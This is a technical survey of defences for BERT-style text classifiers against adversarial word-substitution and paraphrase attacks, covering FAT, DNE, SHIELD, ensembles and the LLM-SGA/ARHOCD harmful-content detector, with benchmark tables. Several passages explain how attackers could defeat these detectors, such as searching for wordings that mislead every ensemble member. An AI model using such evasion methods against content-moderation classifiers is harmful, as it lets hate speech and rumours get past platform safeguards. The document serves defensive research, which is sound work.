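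The first comparison was between the change found by one gradient step and the change found by several, and over 90% of the entries in δ had the same sign. The second comparison was between the changes found for the same text in successive epochs (complete passes through the training data), and between 77% and 97% of the entries had the same sign. Most of the extra steps therefore seemed to repeat work, and the previous epoch's result seemed a useful starting point.

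FAT stores the last change found for each training text, δ′. In the next epoch, it starts from

δ₀ = U(0, ε₀) ⊙ sign(δ′) / √(nd)

and takes a single step:

δ = δ₀ + ε g / ‖g‖

The text has n words, each with a vector of d numbers. U(0, ε₀) is a table of random numbers between 0 and ε₀, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The starting change therefore keeps the old directions but draws new random sizes. Yang and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2. The idea also exists in image classification, where *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts single-step training from changes found in the previous batch, in the previous epoch or over all training so far.

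FAT needs two backward passes per text in each epoch, and PGD with five steps needs six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take about as much computation as ten of PGD, and Yang and colleagues compared the two on that basis. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack.

| Training | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.3% | 20.5% | 6.5% |
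| PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3% | 21.3% | 37.2% | 32.8% |
| FAT with a random start, 30 epochs | 67.3% | 49.8% | 60.8% | 48.6% |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8% | 55.1% | 62.3% | 48.0% |

The remembered start accounts for little of FAT's improvement over PGD, though Yang and colleagues call it crucial. On IMDB under TextFooler, FAT with a random start was 41 points ahead of PGD, and the remembered start added another 3.5. On AG News, the remembered start slightly lowered accuracy under BERT-Attack.

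The single step is unlikely to explain the rest, since it finds almost the same directions as several steps. The additional epochs may explain more, because robustness rose quickly early in training and levelled off after about 30 epochs. The size of the change may also matter, given Li and colleagues' findings on ε. Yang and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these causes, because they took the PGD figures from an earlier paper and did not train PGD for 30 epochs.

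As ε varied from 0.1 to 1.0, accuracy under TextFooler peaked at 0.2 and fell markedly above that. As with FreeLB++, excessive values made the training less useful.

FAT can save more time by updating δ only in some epochs and reusing it in the others. Updating it every third epoch reduced training time by a third. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB, but only from 62.3% to 60.1% on AG News.

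Two further tests of FAT gave different results. Under GBDA, a white-box attack, FAT raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 0.4% to 46.8%. In Chai and colleagues' tests on PHEME, it made almost no difference. The TFAdjusted attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 58% against undefended BERT, and TREPAT succeeded 44% of the time with or without FAT. PHEME's tweets are much shorter than IMDB reviews, and the attacks were different, but the gap between the results is large enough that FAT needs more testing.

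### ASCC and DNE: staying among the synonyms

A limit on size treats every direction alike, although an attacker can only move a word's vector to that of another word. ASCC and DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) restrict the search to the region spanned by a word and its synonyms. Every point in this region, called the convex hull, is a weighted average:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_mv_m

where the v's are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, and the weights are at least zero and add up to 1.

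In the earlier example of interval bound propagation, the box around "dull", "boring" and "drab" included a corner that matched no word and prevented certification. The convex hull of the same three vectors is only the line from "boring" to "drab". Every score on that line lies between −3 and −1, so no point on it changes the label.

With a score this simple, the worst point of the hull is always an actual word, but in a real network it may be a mixture, such as 60% "drab" and 40% "boring", that no attacker could submit.

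ASCC finds damaging weights by following the gradient. It favours sparse mixtures, in which one or two words have most of the weight, because these are closer to real substitutions. DNE draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1, and trains on the resulting virtual sentences. To classify a new text, it generates several variants in the same way and combines their predictions, so it also resembles a random-noise defence.

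When DNE combines predictions, it gives more weight to those with a larger margin, which is the gap in probability between the most probable label and the others. Suppose two variants of a review each get a probability of 0.55 for positive, and a third gets 0.90 for negative. A majority vote would label the review positive. The margins are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, so if weights are proportional to margins, the negative label wins by 0.80 to 0.20.

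DNE's rule assumes that confident predictions are more often correct. Chai and colleagues object that adversarial inputs can produce confident errors, and cite an image classifier that labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% probability. When they replaced their detector's weighting method with DNE's rule, ExplainDrive's success rate rose from 13.2% to 15.3%. The difference is small, so the assumption seems to hold well enough to be useful.

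In Li and colleagues' benchmark, DNE and ASCC reached only 28.7% and 28.2% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. The benchmark averaged DNE's logits instead of weighting them by margin, which may have lowered its accuracy. The mismatch between the defender's and attacker's synonym lists had a larger effect, as accuracy was 11 to 16 points higher with a shared list.

### Does it matter that a changed vector is not a word?

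Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who can change vectors is "strictly stronger" than one who can only change text, because it can make changes that no sentence could produce. This is true for word substitution if the changes have no size limit, because the adversary can imitate swapping "dull" for "drab" by adding the difference between their vectors. But if the limit ε is smaller than that difference, the adversary cannot imitate the swap.

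Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *MPAT*. They see no good value for ε, because they consider small changes to vectors benign, closer to natural variation than to an attacker's deliberate changes, while large changes destroy the vectors' meaning. MPAT therefore starts from real text. It paraphrases each training text, replaces some words with synonyms and discards versions that a language model finds improbable. During training, it picks one of the remaining versions at random, adds a small gradient-based change to its vectors, and penalises any difference between the network's final representations of this version and the original.

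Formento and colleagues found the words nearest to FreeLB++'s altered vectors. In a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". They found that training with so many steps weakened the defence, which they attribute to such substitutions. On MR, FreeLB++ reached 16.4% accuracy under TextFooler, hardly more than the 13.8% of ordinary training and far below SemRoDe's 39.0%.

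That example comes from an extreme setting, in which Formento and colleagues used about 30 steps of length 5, allowing a total change of up to 150. In the norm experiment by Li and colleagues, a limit of 1 had the same effect as no limit. This implies that the total change stayed below 1, so the vectors probably did not turn into unrelated words. TextFooler also made a poor substitution in the same news item, replacing "majors", which here means golf tournaments, with "commandant".

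The other evidence suggests that training on real words is neither necessary nor enough. FreeLB++ never substitutes words, yet on AG News it did better under TextFooler than augmentation with real attacked texts (51.5% against 38.6%). On MR, augmentation failed even though its training texts consisted entirely of real words. SemRoDe used texts from the same attack with much better results, so how a method uses its altered inputs can matter more than whether they are readable.

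The objection is strongest for paraphrase, because many paraphrases change the number of words, and neither adding δ nor mixing synonyms does this. These methods might still make a network more stable in general, but only methods that start from rewritten text train it on such changes directly.

### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Needs an attack program for training | Needs a synonym set | Main settings to choose |
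|---|---|---|---|
| AT, MixADA, MRAT | Yes | Only if the attack uses one | Number of attacked texts; how to blend them |
| SemRoDe | Yes | Only if the attack uses one | Measure of distance and its weight |
| PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT | No | No | Size limit, step length and number of steps |
| FreeLB++ | No | No | Step length and number of steps |
| FAT | No | No | Size of the single step; number of epochs |
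| ASCC, DNE | No | Yes, for every word | Extent of the synonym sets |

The gradient methods need the least information, but they can be slow. Formento and colleagues found that FreeLB++ took almost 13 times the ordinary training time on MR, while SemRoDe took about 3.4 times, including the time to generate the attacked texts.

Choosing the settings can require an attack even if training does not. Li and colleagues had to test FreeLB++ with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack to find that it works best with 30 steps. A developer going by clean accuracy alone would have stopped at 5.

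## Ensembles of several models

Adversarial training strengthens one network, but an attacker who finds a remaining weakness can still change the label. An ensemble of separately trained models can compensate if their weaknesses differ, so that when a text fools one model, the others still classify it correctly.

### Whether attacks transfer between models

An adversarial text transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not target. Chai and colleagues consider transfer a serious problem for existing ensembles, citing the TextFooler paper. According to them, texts made for a convolutional network in that paper fooled an LSTM 84.9% of the time and BERT 90.2%.

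Those figures are accuracies, not success rates. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and measured how many the other models labelled correctly.

| Texts made to fool | Accuracy of convolutional network | Accuracy of LSTM | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

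The original table's caption labels the numbers as accuracies, and the discussion is consistent with this. Jin and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily in textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than in text classification. Their entailment figures are lower, between 49.4% and 67.7%, so a lower number must mean more transfer.

The texts that fooled the convolutional network therefore fooled the LSTM about 15% of the time and BERT about 10%. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the attack, because the LSTM mislabelled 10% of the unaltered reviews and BERT 9%. This evidence favours ensembles, although Chai and colleagues cite it against them.

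One fooled model can still make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose these three models vote on the texts that fooled the convolutional network. The majority is wrong whenever the LSTM or BERT is also wrong, which happens for 15% to 25% of the texts, depending on how much their errors overlap. BERT alone would be wrong on only 10%, but a developer cannot know in advance which model an attacker will target.

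Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, report results that fit this calculation. They trained ten LSTMs on IMDB, with word vectors of 100 to 1,100 numbers, and attacked each one with a method based on TextFooler. Each model was 22% to 33% accurate on the texts made to fool it and 68% to 86% accurate on those made to fool the others.

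A majority vote of three models was 78% to 86% accurate on the adversarial texts made for seven of the ten LSTMs. It was only 64% to 68% accurate on the texts made for the other three, which were probably the ensemble's own members. On those texts, the vote was far more accurate than the targeted model but less accurate than any of the nine others.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the different vector lengths, and recommend building ensembles from models with different lengths. However, training the models separately may be enough to reduce transfer. When Si and colleagues retrained BERT with only a new random seed, it correctly labelled most of the IMDB texts that had fooled the original. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report only one LSTM for each vector length, so their results cannot separate the effect of length from that of separate training.

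The same retrained BERT mislabelled more than half of the adversarial excerpts from SST-2, so transfer seems to be more common with short texts. An ensemble of similar models may therefore protect tweets less well than long reviews.

All these experiments created adversarial texts by attacking a single model and then tested those texts on other models. An attacker who can query the whole ensemble can instead search for words that lower its combined score, which may work even when few adversarial texts transfer between its members.

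### Fixed weights, learned weights and selection

Suppose three models give a disguised spam email probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80 of being spam. The plain average is 0.57, so the ensemble catches it. If the first model had a weight of 0.6 because it did best in development, and the others had 0.2 each, the weighted average would be 0.46 and the email would get through.

ARText, which Li and Chai developed in 2022, has fixed weights of this kind. They tested it on spam emails and spam reviews, and later worked on ARHOCD as well. ARText combines several types of network, including a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM). The networks train on different samples of the data and on adversarial texts. After training, each network's weight stays the same for every text, even one designed to exploit that weight.

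Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024) introduced ARDEL in *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning*. ARDEL sets new weights for each text. Its members include BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the weights from features of the text. Another model looks for signs of an attack, so that ARDEL can give less weight to the members most vulnerable to it. In the spam example, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would raise the average to 0.64.

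ARDEL also includes adversarial training and RSMI, which adds random noise to the input and masks part of it. On AG News, Waghela and colleagues report 82.7% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 10.2% for undefended BERT. The adversarial training used texts generated by TextFooler, so ARDEL was tested on an attack it had been trained against. They isolated the ensemble's effect on two sentence-pair tasks: QNLI, which involves determining whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI, an entailment task.

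| Version | QNLI: clean | QNLI: under TextFooler | MNLI: clean | MNLI: under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 90.8% | 21.5% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| RSMI | 87.4% | 35.2% | 82.1% | 31.1% |
| RSMI and ensemble | 86.4% | 61.4% | 83.4% | 60.8% |

The ensemble added 26 and 30 points to RSMI. But the comparison has no version with equal weights, so the gain could come entirely from using several models rather than from the random forest.

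EnsSel chooses among predictions instead of weighting them all. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) developed it for image networks. The method discards highly uncertain predictions, and Chai and colleagues describe their version as choosing the least uncertain one.

Uncertainty here depends on both how close a probability is to one half and how widely the distribution over that probability is spread. The EnsSel paper describes one approach that treats a network's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the distribution that DNE uses to draw its weights. Parameters of 90 and 10 give an average probability of 0.9 for the first label, and so do parameters of 9 and 1. The larger parameters concentrate the distribution more tightly around 0.9, so they represent less uncertainty.

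Selection can remove a fooled model's influence completely, but it fails if an attack makes that model confident in a wrong prediction. Chai and colleagues also object that forcing some weights to zero makes the ensemble less flexible.

### SHIELD: several heads on one encoder

Running several language models takes a lot of memory. Le, Park and Lee (2020) could not train several copies of BERT at once on their graphics card. Their method, *SHIELD*, keeps one trained network and replaces only its last layer with K small classifiers, called heads (K = 5 in their experiments).

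The encoder, which is the rest of the network, turns a text into a vector, and each head computes its own logits ỹ_j from it. SHIELD combines them as

ŷ = (1/K) Σ α_j w_j ỹ_j

A small trained layer calculates w_j, the weight of head j, from the text's vector and all the heads' logits. The factor α_j adds randomness:

α = softmax((w + g) / τ)

where g is random noise and τ is a temperature. A low temperature gives one head nearly all the weight, for example 0.94 out of 1. Because the noise is random and w depends on the text, the combination changes from one query to the next.

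The heads would add little if they all learned the same rule, so training searches for a different small architecture for each head. It also rewards differences between the heads' gradients with respect to the word vectors, which encourages the heads to respond to different words.

Like the random-noise defences, SHIELD is designed to mislead attacks that compare scores. In Le and colleagues' illustration, the best edit against a fixed classifier changes "dirty" to "dirrty". With SHIELD, the attacker receives inconsistent scores and chooses a less damaging edit, changing "people" to "pe0ple".

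The SHIELD paper reports relative gains of 15% to 70% in average accuracy against 14 attacks, so a 15% gain could be a rise from 20% to 23%. Performance on clean text hardly changed.

Gupta and colleagues found much less benefit when they tested SHIELD with BERT on four datasets and five attacks. The survival rate rose in 12 of the 20 comparisons and fell in eight. The largest gain was 4 points, against TextBugger on AG News, and the largest loss was 15 points, from 37.3% to 22.3%, against the same attack on MR. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on every dataset. The study did not limit the number of queries, which may have given attacks more chances to find a set of weights that misclassified the text.

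The shared encoder is another limitation, because if a changed word moves the encoder's vector far enough, all five heads receive the same misleading input. SHIELD is therefore closer to a single model with a random final layer than to an ensemble of separately trained networks.

### LLM-SGA: averaging over paraphrases

Chai and colleagues combine model ensembles with two techniques from other families: rewriting the input and sampling many versions of it. Their framework, LLM-SGA (Large Language Model-based Sample Generation and Aggregation), has three steps:

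1. LLaMA receives the text, with a warning that it may contain misspellings, substituted synonyms or rephrasing, and writes N paraphrases with the same meaning.
2. The detector gives the original text and each paraphrase a probability of being harmful.
3. The framework averages the N + 1 probabilities and labels the text harmful if the average exceeds a threshold ε.

The reasoning relies on two properties that Chai and colleagues call invariances. First, an attacker has to preserve the message, so a paraphrase of the altered text should mean the same as the original. Second, the detector caught the original, so it should catch most other wordings too, and one adversarial wording should have little effect on the average.

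LLM-SGA works with one detector or several. Using five detectors (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) instead of BERT alone reduced TREPAT's success rate on PHEME from 23.3% to 15.0% and ExplainDrive's from 31.9% to 19.7%. TFAdjusted's success rate fell only slightly, from 16.4% to 15.2%.

### The bound on correct detection

Chai and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of a correct label. Let μ be the expected probability of harm over texts with the same meaning, σ² the variance of those probabilities, and δ the distance between μ and the threshold ε. Then

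P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²]

This has the form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its expected value. If μ is on the correct side of the threshold, the average can give the wrong label only if it is at least δ away from μ. With σ² = 0.04, δ = 0.2 and N = 9, the bound is 1 − 0.04 / (10 × 0.04) = 0.9.

The formula takes the variance of the average to be σ²/(N + 1), which requires the predictions to be uncorrelated. Chai and colleagues' main text does not state this condition, and it is unlikely to hold. The same detector scores every version, and all the paraphrases come from one text, so they are likely to share words and errors. If every pair of predictions has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

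σ²(1 + Nρ) / (N + 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and the same values as before, this is 0.022 instead of 0.004, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

| Paraphrases (N) | Bound, ρ = 0 | Bound, ρ = 0.1 | Bound, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Enough paraphrases would make a correct label almost certain if there were no correlation, but with a correlation of 0.5 the bound never exceeds 0.50, no matter how many paraphrases the language model writes.

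A second formula, for M detectors, gives a bound of 0.98 with five detectors and the same values. If all 50 predictions correlate at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.49. Detectors trained on the same data often make errors on the same texts, so adding models does not remove this correlation.

The bound also assumes that the attacked text has the same expected score as its paraphrases, because they share a meaning. This assumption fails because an attacker chooses a wording that the detector scores unusually low. The failure has little effect if only one of ten scores is affected. For example, if the attacked text scores 0.2 and the nine paraphrases average 0.7, the average of all ten is 0.65, and the framework still labels the text harmful at a threshold of 0.5.

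The problem is more serious if the attack carries over into the paraphrases. LLaMA receives only the altered text and may keep its misleading words. An attacker who can query the whole system could search for wordings whose paraphrases also score low. The relevant μ could then be on the wrong side of the threshold. With μ = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, δ is still 0.2, but the same inequality gives a probability of at least 0.9 that the label is wrong, and more paraphrases would make the error more certain.

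Chai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the detector performs better than random guessing. That assumption concerns its average performance, but the bound requires μ to be on the correct side for the particular text. In their experiments, attack success rates fell as they added paraphrases and detectors, so averaging does help in practice, though the bound does not guarantee that it will help for any given post.

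### ARHOCD: weighting the grid

ARHOCD (Adversarially Robust Harmful Online Content Detector), Chai and colleagues' full system, applies M detectors to a post and N paraphrases of it, and learns a weight for each pair of detector and text. With five detectors and nine paraphrases, labelling one post takes 50 classifications as well as generating the paraphrases, which Chai and colleagues consider practical.

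The weights start from a rule based on variance. The following table gives three detectors' invented probabilities of harm for a harmful post.

| Detector | Attacked text | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Variance across texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| RoBERTa | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| ALBERT | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.062 |
| Variance across detectors | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.002 | |

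ARHOCD gives less weight to texts on which the detectors disagree and to detectors whose predictions vary between versions of the text. Here, RoBERTa's predictions for the two paraphrases would get the most weight, and BERT's prediction for the attacked text would get the least.

Chai and colleagues justify the rule by splitting a text's average squared error into two parts:

error = variance across detectors + (average prediction − correct label)²

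They argue that the second part has the same expected value for every version because all versions mean the same thing, so a higher variance implies a higher error. An attack can break this assumption too. If all three detectors gave the attacked text a probability of 0.2, the variance would be zero, but the error would be (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The rule would give that text more weight than either paraphrase. It therefore works against attacks that fool some of the detectors, but not against those that transfer to all of them.

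The starting weights are also fairly cautious. ARHOCD draws each one from a log-normal distribution, whose median is

exp(e^(−ασ_n²) + e^(−βσ_m²))

where σ_n² is the variance for text n, σ_m² is the variance for detector m, and α and β are positive settings. Each term inside the outer brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the median weight of one prediction can be at most e², or about 7.4 times, that of another. Chai and colleagues say the exponential form strictly suppresses very inaccurate predictions, but on its own it cannot come close to removing them.

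A neural network then adjusts the weights. It uses self-attention, which relates the items in a list to one another, to find patterns in the rows and columns of the grid. Training rewards correct final predictions and penalises departures from the variance rule. The network can therefore learn exceptions to the rule if the training data contain them.

ARHOCD must also train its detectors and its weighting network on different texts, because detectors look more reliable on texts they have already learned from. Chai and colleagues divide the data in two and add adversarial texts to both parts. They train the detectors on one part with the weighting network fixed, then train the weighting network on the other part with the detectors fixed, and repeat both steps until the results stabilise. A platform can avoid retraining its detectors by training only the weighting network, with somewhat worse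 results.

### Which parts of ARHOCD help

Chai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of ARHOCD and measured attack success rates on PHEME. They tested three known attacks (DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted and TREPAT), which also supplied texts for training, and one new attack, ExplainDrive.

| Version | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARHOCD | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| BERT only | 14.9% | 30.7% |
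| XLNet only | 13.6% | 23.1% |
| Without the variance rule | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Variance rule only, with no learned adjustment | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Fixed weights | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| DNE's margin-based weights | 11.7% | 15.3% |
| Selection of the most confident detector | 12.1% | 16.5% |
| Adversarial training for the detectors only | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| No adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |

Using several models matters most, especially against the new attack. XLNet had the lowest attack success rates of the five single detectors, but the full ensemble reduced the new attack's success rate by a further 10 points. The choice of weights matters much less. Fixed weights, the simplest option, were only 1.6 points worse than the full method against the new attack and 1.2 points worse against the known ones. Selecting the most confident detector was the worst way to combine predictions, which is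 expected if attacks can produce confident errors.

These tests do not include a version of ARHOCD without paraphrases, so they do not show how much paraphrasing adds to five adversarially trained detectors.

Chai and colleagues also tested all the versions on the same stored adversarial texts, although they assume an attacker who knows the details of the detector. The success rates therefore measure how well finished attacks transfer to each version. An attacker who queried ARHOCD while choosing words might do considerably better, particularly by finding wordings that mislead all five detectors.

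## The families compared on the same tests

Researchers who introduce a defence usually choose the datasets and attacks used to test it, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Three groups have each run many defences through the same tests, and in each case the group's own method came out best. Li and colleagues found adversarial training strongest in 2021, Wang and Lin favoured regularisation in January 2025, and Chai and colleagues got the best results in December 2025 by combining paraphrases with several models.

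| | Li and colleagues | Wang and Lin | Chai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive defences | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random noise | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Regularisation | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Ensembles | 0 | 0 | 3, plus their own |
| Datasets | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Test texts per dataset | 1,000 | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 100 to 1,032 |
| Attacks | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack | TextFooler, TextBugger | DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted, TREPAT, ExplainDrive |

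None of the three groups reports results for a structure-based defence.

### 2021: word substitution in news and film reviews

Earlier studies gave attackers different synonym lists, query limits and caps on the share of words changed. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues applied the same limits to every attack. They trained BERT with ten existing defences and with FreeLB++, their version of FreeLB without a limit on perturbation size, then attacked each defended classifier. Defenders used a different synonym list from attackers, and defences that combine predictions did so by averaging logits.

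The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, so higher figures are better for the defender.

| Defence | Family | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | Adversarial training | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
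| MixADA | Adversarial training | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | Adversarial training | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | Adversarial training | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | Adversarial training | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| DNE | Adversarial training | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | Adversarial training | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
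| FreeLB++ | Adversarial training | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| InfoBERT | Regularisation | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SAFER | Random noise | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | Random noise | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

FreeLB++ came first in five of the six tests. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK came first and five other defences also did better than FreeLB++. On IMDB, FreeLB++ led SAFER by only 2.9 points under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack, although Li and colleagues say it won by a large margin under every attack. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 texts and has a margin of error of about three points, so SAFER may be just as good against those two attacks.

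Results vary so much within families that family averages would be misleading. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, accuracy ranged from 7.4% to 39.9% among adversarial-training methods. The ranking of defences also changes with the type of text. Under TextFooler, adding attacked texts to the training set was the second-best defence on AG News but tied for last on IMDB, while SAFER rose from joint fifth on AG News to second on IMDB.

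Part of FreeLB++'s lead may also come from better settings. Li and colleagues tested different numbers of search steps against the same three attacks and chose 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB, but they mostly kept the existing defences at the settings from their original papers.

### January 2025: temperature scaling on six datasets

Wang and Lin considered the 2021 benchmark too narrow because it covered only two datasets, both for text classification, and no defences newer than 2021. They limited their own benchmark to defences that need neither a synonym list nor a particular network design, which ruled out SAFER and ASCC.

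Wang and Lin used film-review sentences from SST-2 and MR, paraphrase pairs from MRPC, and SciTail, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They also used SIQA and CSQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense with three and five possible answers respectively. They attacked every text in the test sets because they thought the usual small samples could misrepresent how well a defence works.

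The next table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler. The first four columns are for BERT and the last two for RoBERTa. TTSO trains the model at a high temperature, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's variant.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | SIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 44.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 |
| PGD | 8.7 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 47.0 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
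| TAVAT | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 52.2 | 62.3 | 48.5 |
| Flooding-X | 11.6 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 47.4 |
| Standard label smoothing | 12.3 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 48.0 | 59.8 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 50.8 | 59.8 | 46.8 |
| TTSO | 41.6 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| TTSO++ | 43.3 | 38.1 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 63.0 | 50.9 |

TTSO++ had the highest accuracy on all six datasets, but the benefit of high-temperature training varied widely. TTSO added 31 to 39 points on the first three, 8 on SciTail and only about one on each of the commonsense tests. On SIQA, TAVAT outperformed TTSO by three points.

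Gains were small on the commonsense tests, where TextFooler made an average of only 12 to 16 queries per question. With so few queries, uninformative scores had little chance to disrupt its search. This fits the suspicion that the larger gains on other tests partly reflect uncalibrated scores, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

Adversarial training did much worse than in 2021. On SST-2, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT all left the accuracy of BGE-M3, a newer network with 567 million parameters, at about 6.5%, the same as with no defence, while TTSO raised it to 46.0%. But Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, which won the earlier benchmark. They tried five strengths of label smoothing, whereas they ran the three adversarial-training methods with default settings. Those settings allow five steps of length 0.03 from a starting change of about 0.05, so the total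 change could reach only about 0.2.

A longer search might not have helped much on these datasets, because Formento and colleagues found that on MR, FreeLB++ did hardly better than ordinary training. Adversarial training that adds noise to word vectors may work less well on single sentences than on news items and long reviews.

Wang and Lin left large generative models out of their benchmark because, in preliminary tests, Llama 3 and Phi-3 classified unaltered texts less accurately than BERT. Chai and colleagues instead used such models to rewrite the texts that BERT classifies.

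### December 2025: four kinds of attack on harmful content

Chai and colleagues used three datasets: ETHOS for hate speech, PHEME for rumours, and White Supremacist for extremist posts from the Stormfront forum. Their four attacks range from misspelling (DeepWordBug) to paraphrase (TREPAT). They repeated the experiment 20 times and ranked each defence by its worst result across the four attacks, reasoning that an attacker will look for whatever a detector handles badly.

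The table gives attack success rates on PHEME in per cent, so lower is better for the defender. LLM-SGA, Chai and colleagues' method, averages predictions over paraphrases.

| Family | Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Undefended BERT | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Passive | LLM-puri | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Passive | Det&Res | 31.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
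| Random noise | SAFER | 47.3 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 61.4 |
| Random noise | MASKFil | 52.4 | 63.5 | 43.7 | 73.8 |
| Regularisation | FTML | 43.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 | 64.5 |
| Regularisation | OutReg | 44.5 | 42.0 | 37.6 | 56.5 |
| Regularisation | FIM | 56.5 | 59.1 | 52.3 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial training | AT | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial training | MRAT | 46.0 | 53.2 | 46.5 | 73.0 |
| Adversarial training | FAT | 56.3 | 57.1 | 43.6 | 72.1 |
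| Ensemble | ARText | 24.2 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| Ensemble | ARDEL | 21.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| Ensemble | EnsSel | 17.1 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
| Chai and colleagues' own | LLM-SGA, BERT only | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Chai and colleagues' own | LLM-SGA, five models | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The eight random-noise, regularisation and adversarial-training baselines gave little protection against paraphrase. TREPAT succeeded 43.6% of the time against undefended BERT and between 37.6% and 52.3% of the time against these eight. Judging by the variation between runs, OutReg and AT helped, while FTML, MRAT and FIM made BERT easier to fool. The results for SAFER, MASKFil and FAT were too close to undefended BERT's to show whether they helped or hurt. LLM-puri reduced the success rate to 19.8%, and the ensembles reduced it to between 20.2% and 24.4%.

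These results conflict with Chai and colleagues' claims in the same paper that active methods are "generally more effective than the passive ones" and that passive methods are less effective against sentence-level attacks. Both passive baselines beat all eight of those active baselines under every attack, including the paraphrase attack. Only the ensembles, which are also active, matched LLM-puri.

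Chai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey for the statement, and the passive methods they describe in that discussion are spelling correctors and detectors of abnormal text. LLM-puri, a passive method from 2024, rewrites the whole input. The statement may hold for detectors that look for particular traces, but on this evidence it no longer holds for all passive methods. Chai and colleagues also tried detecting adversarial texts as an alternative defence and found it less effective than their own detector.

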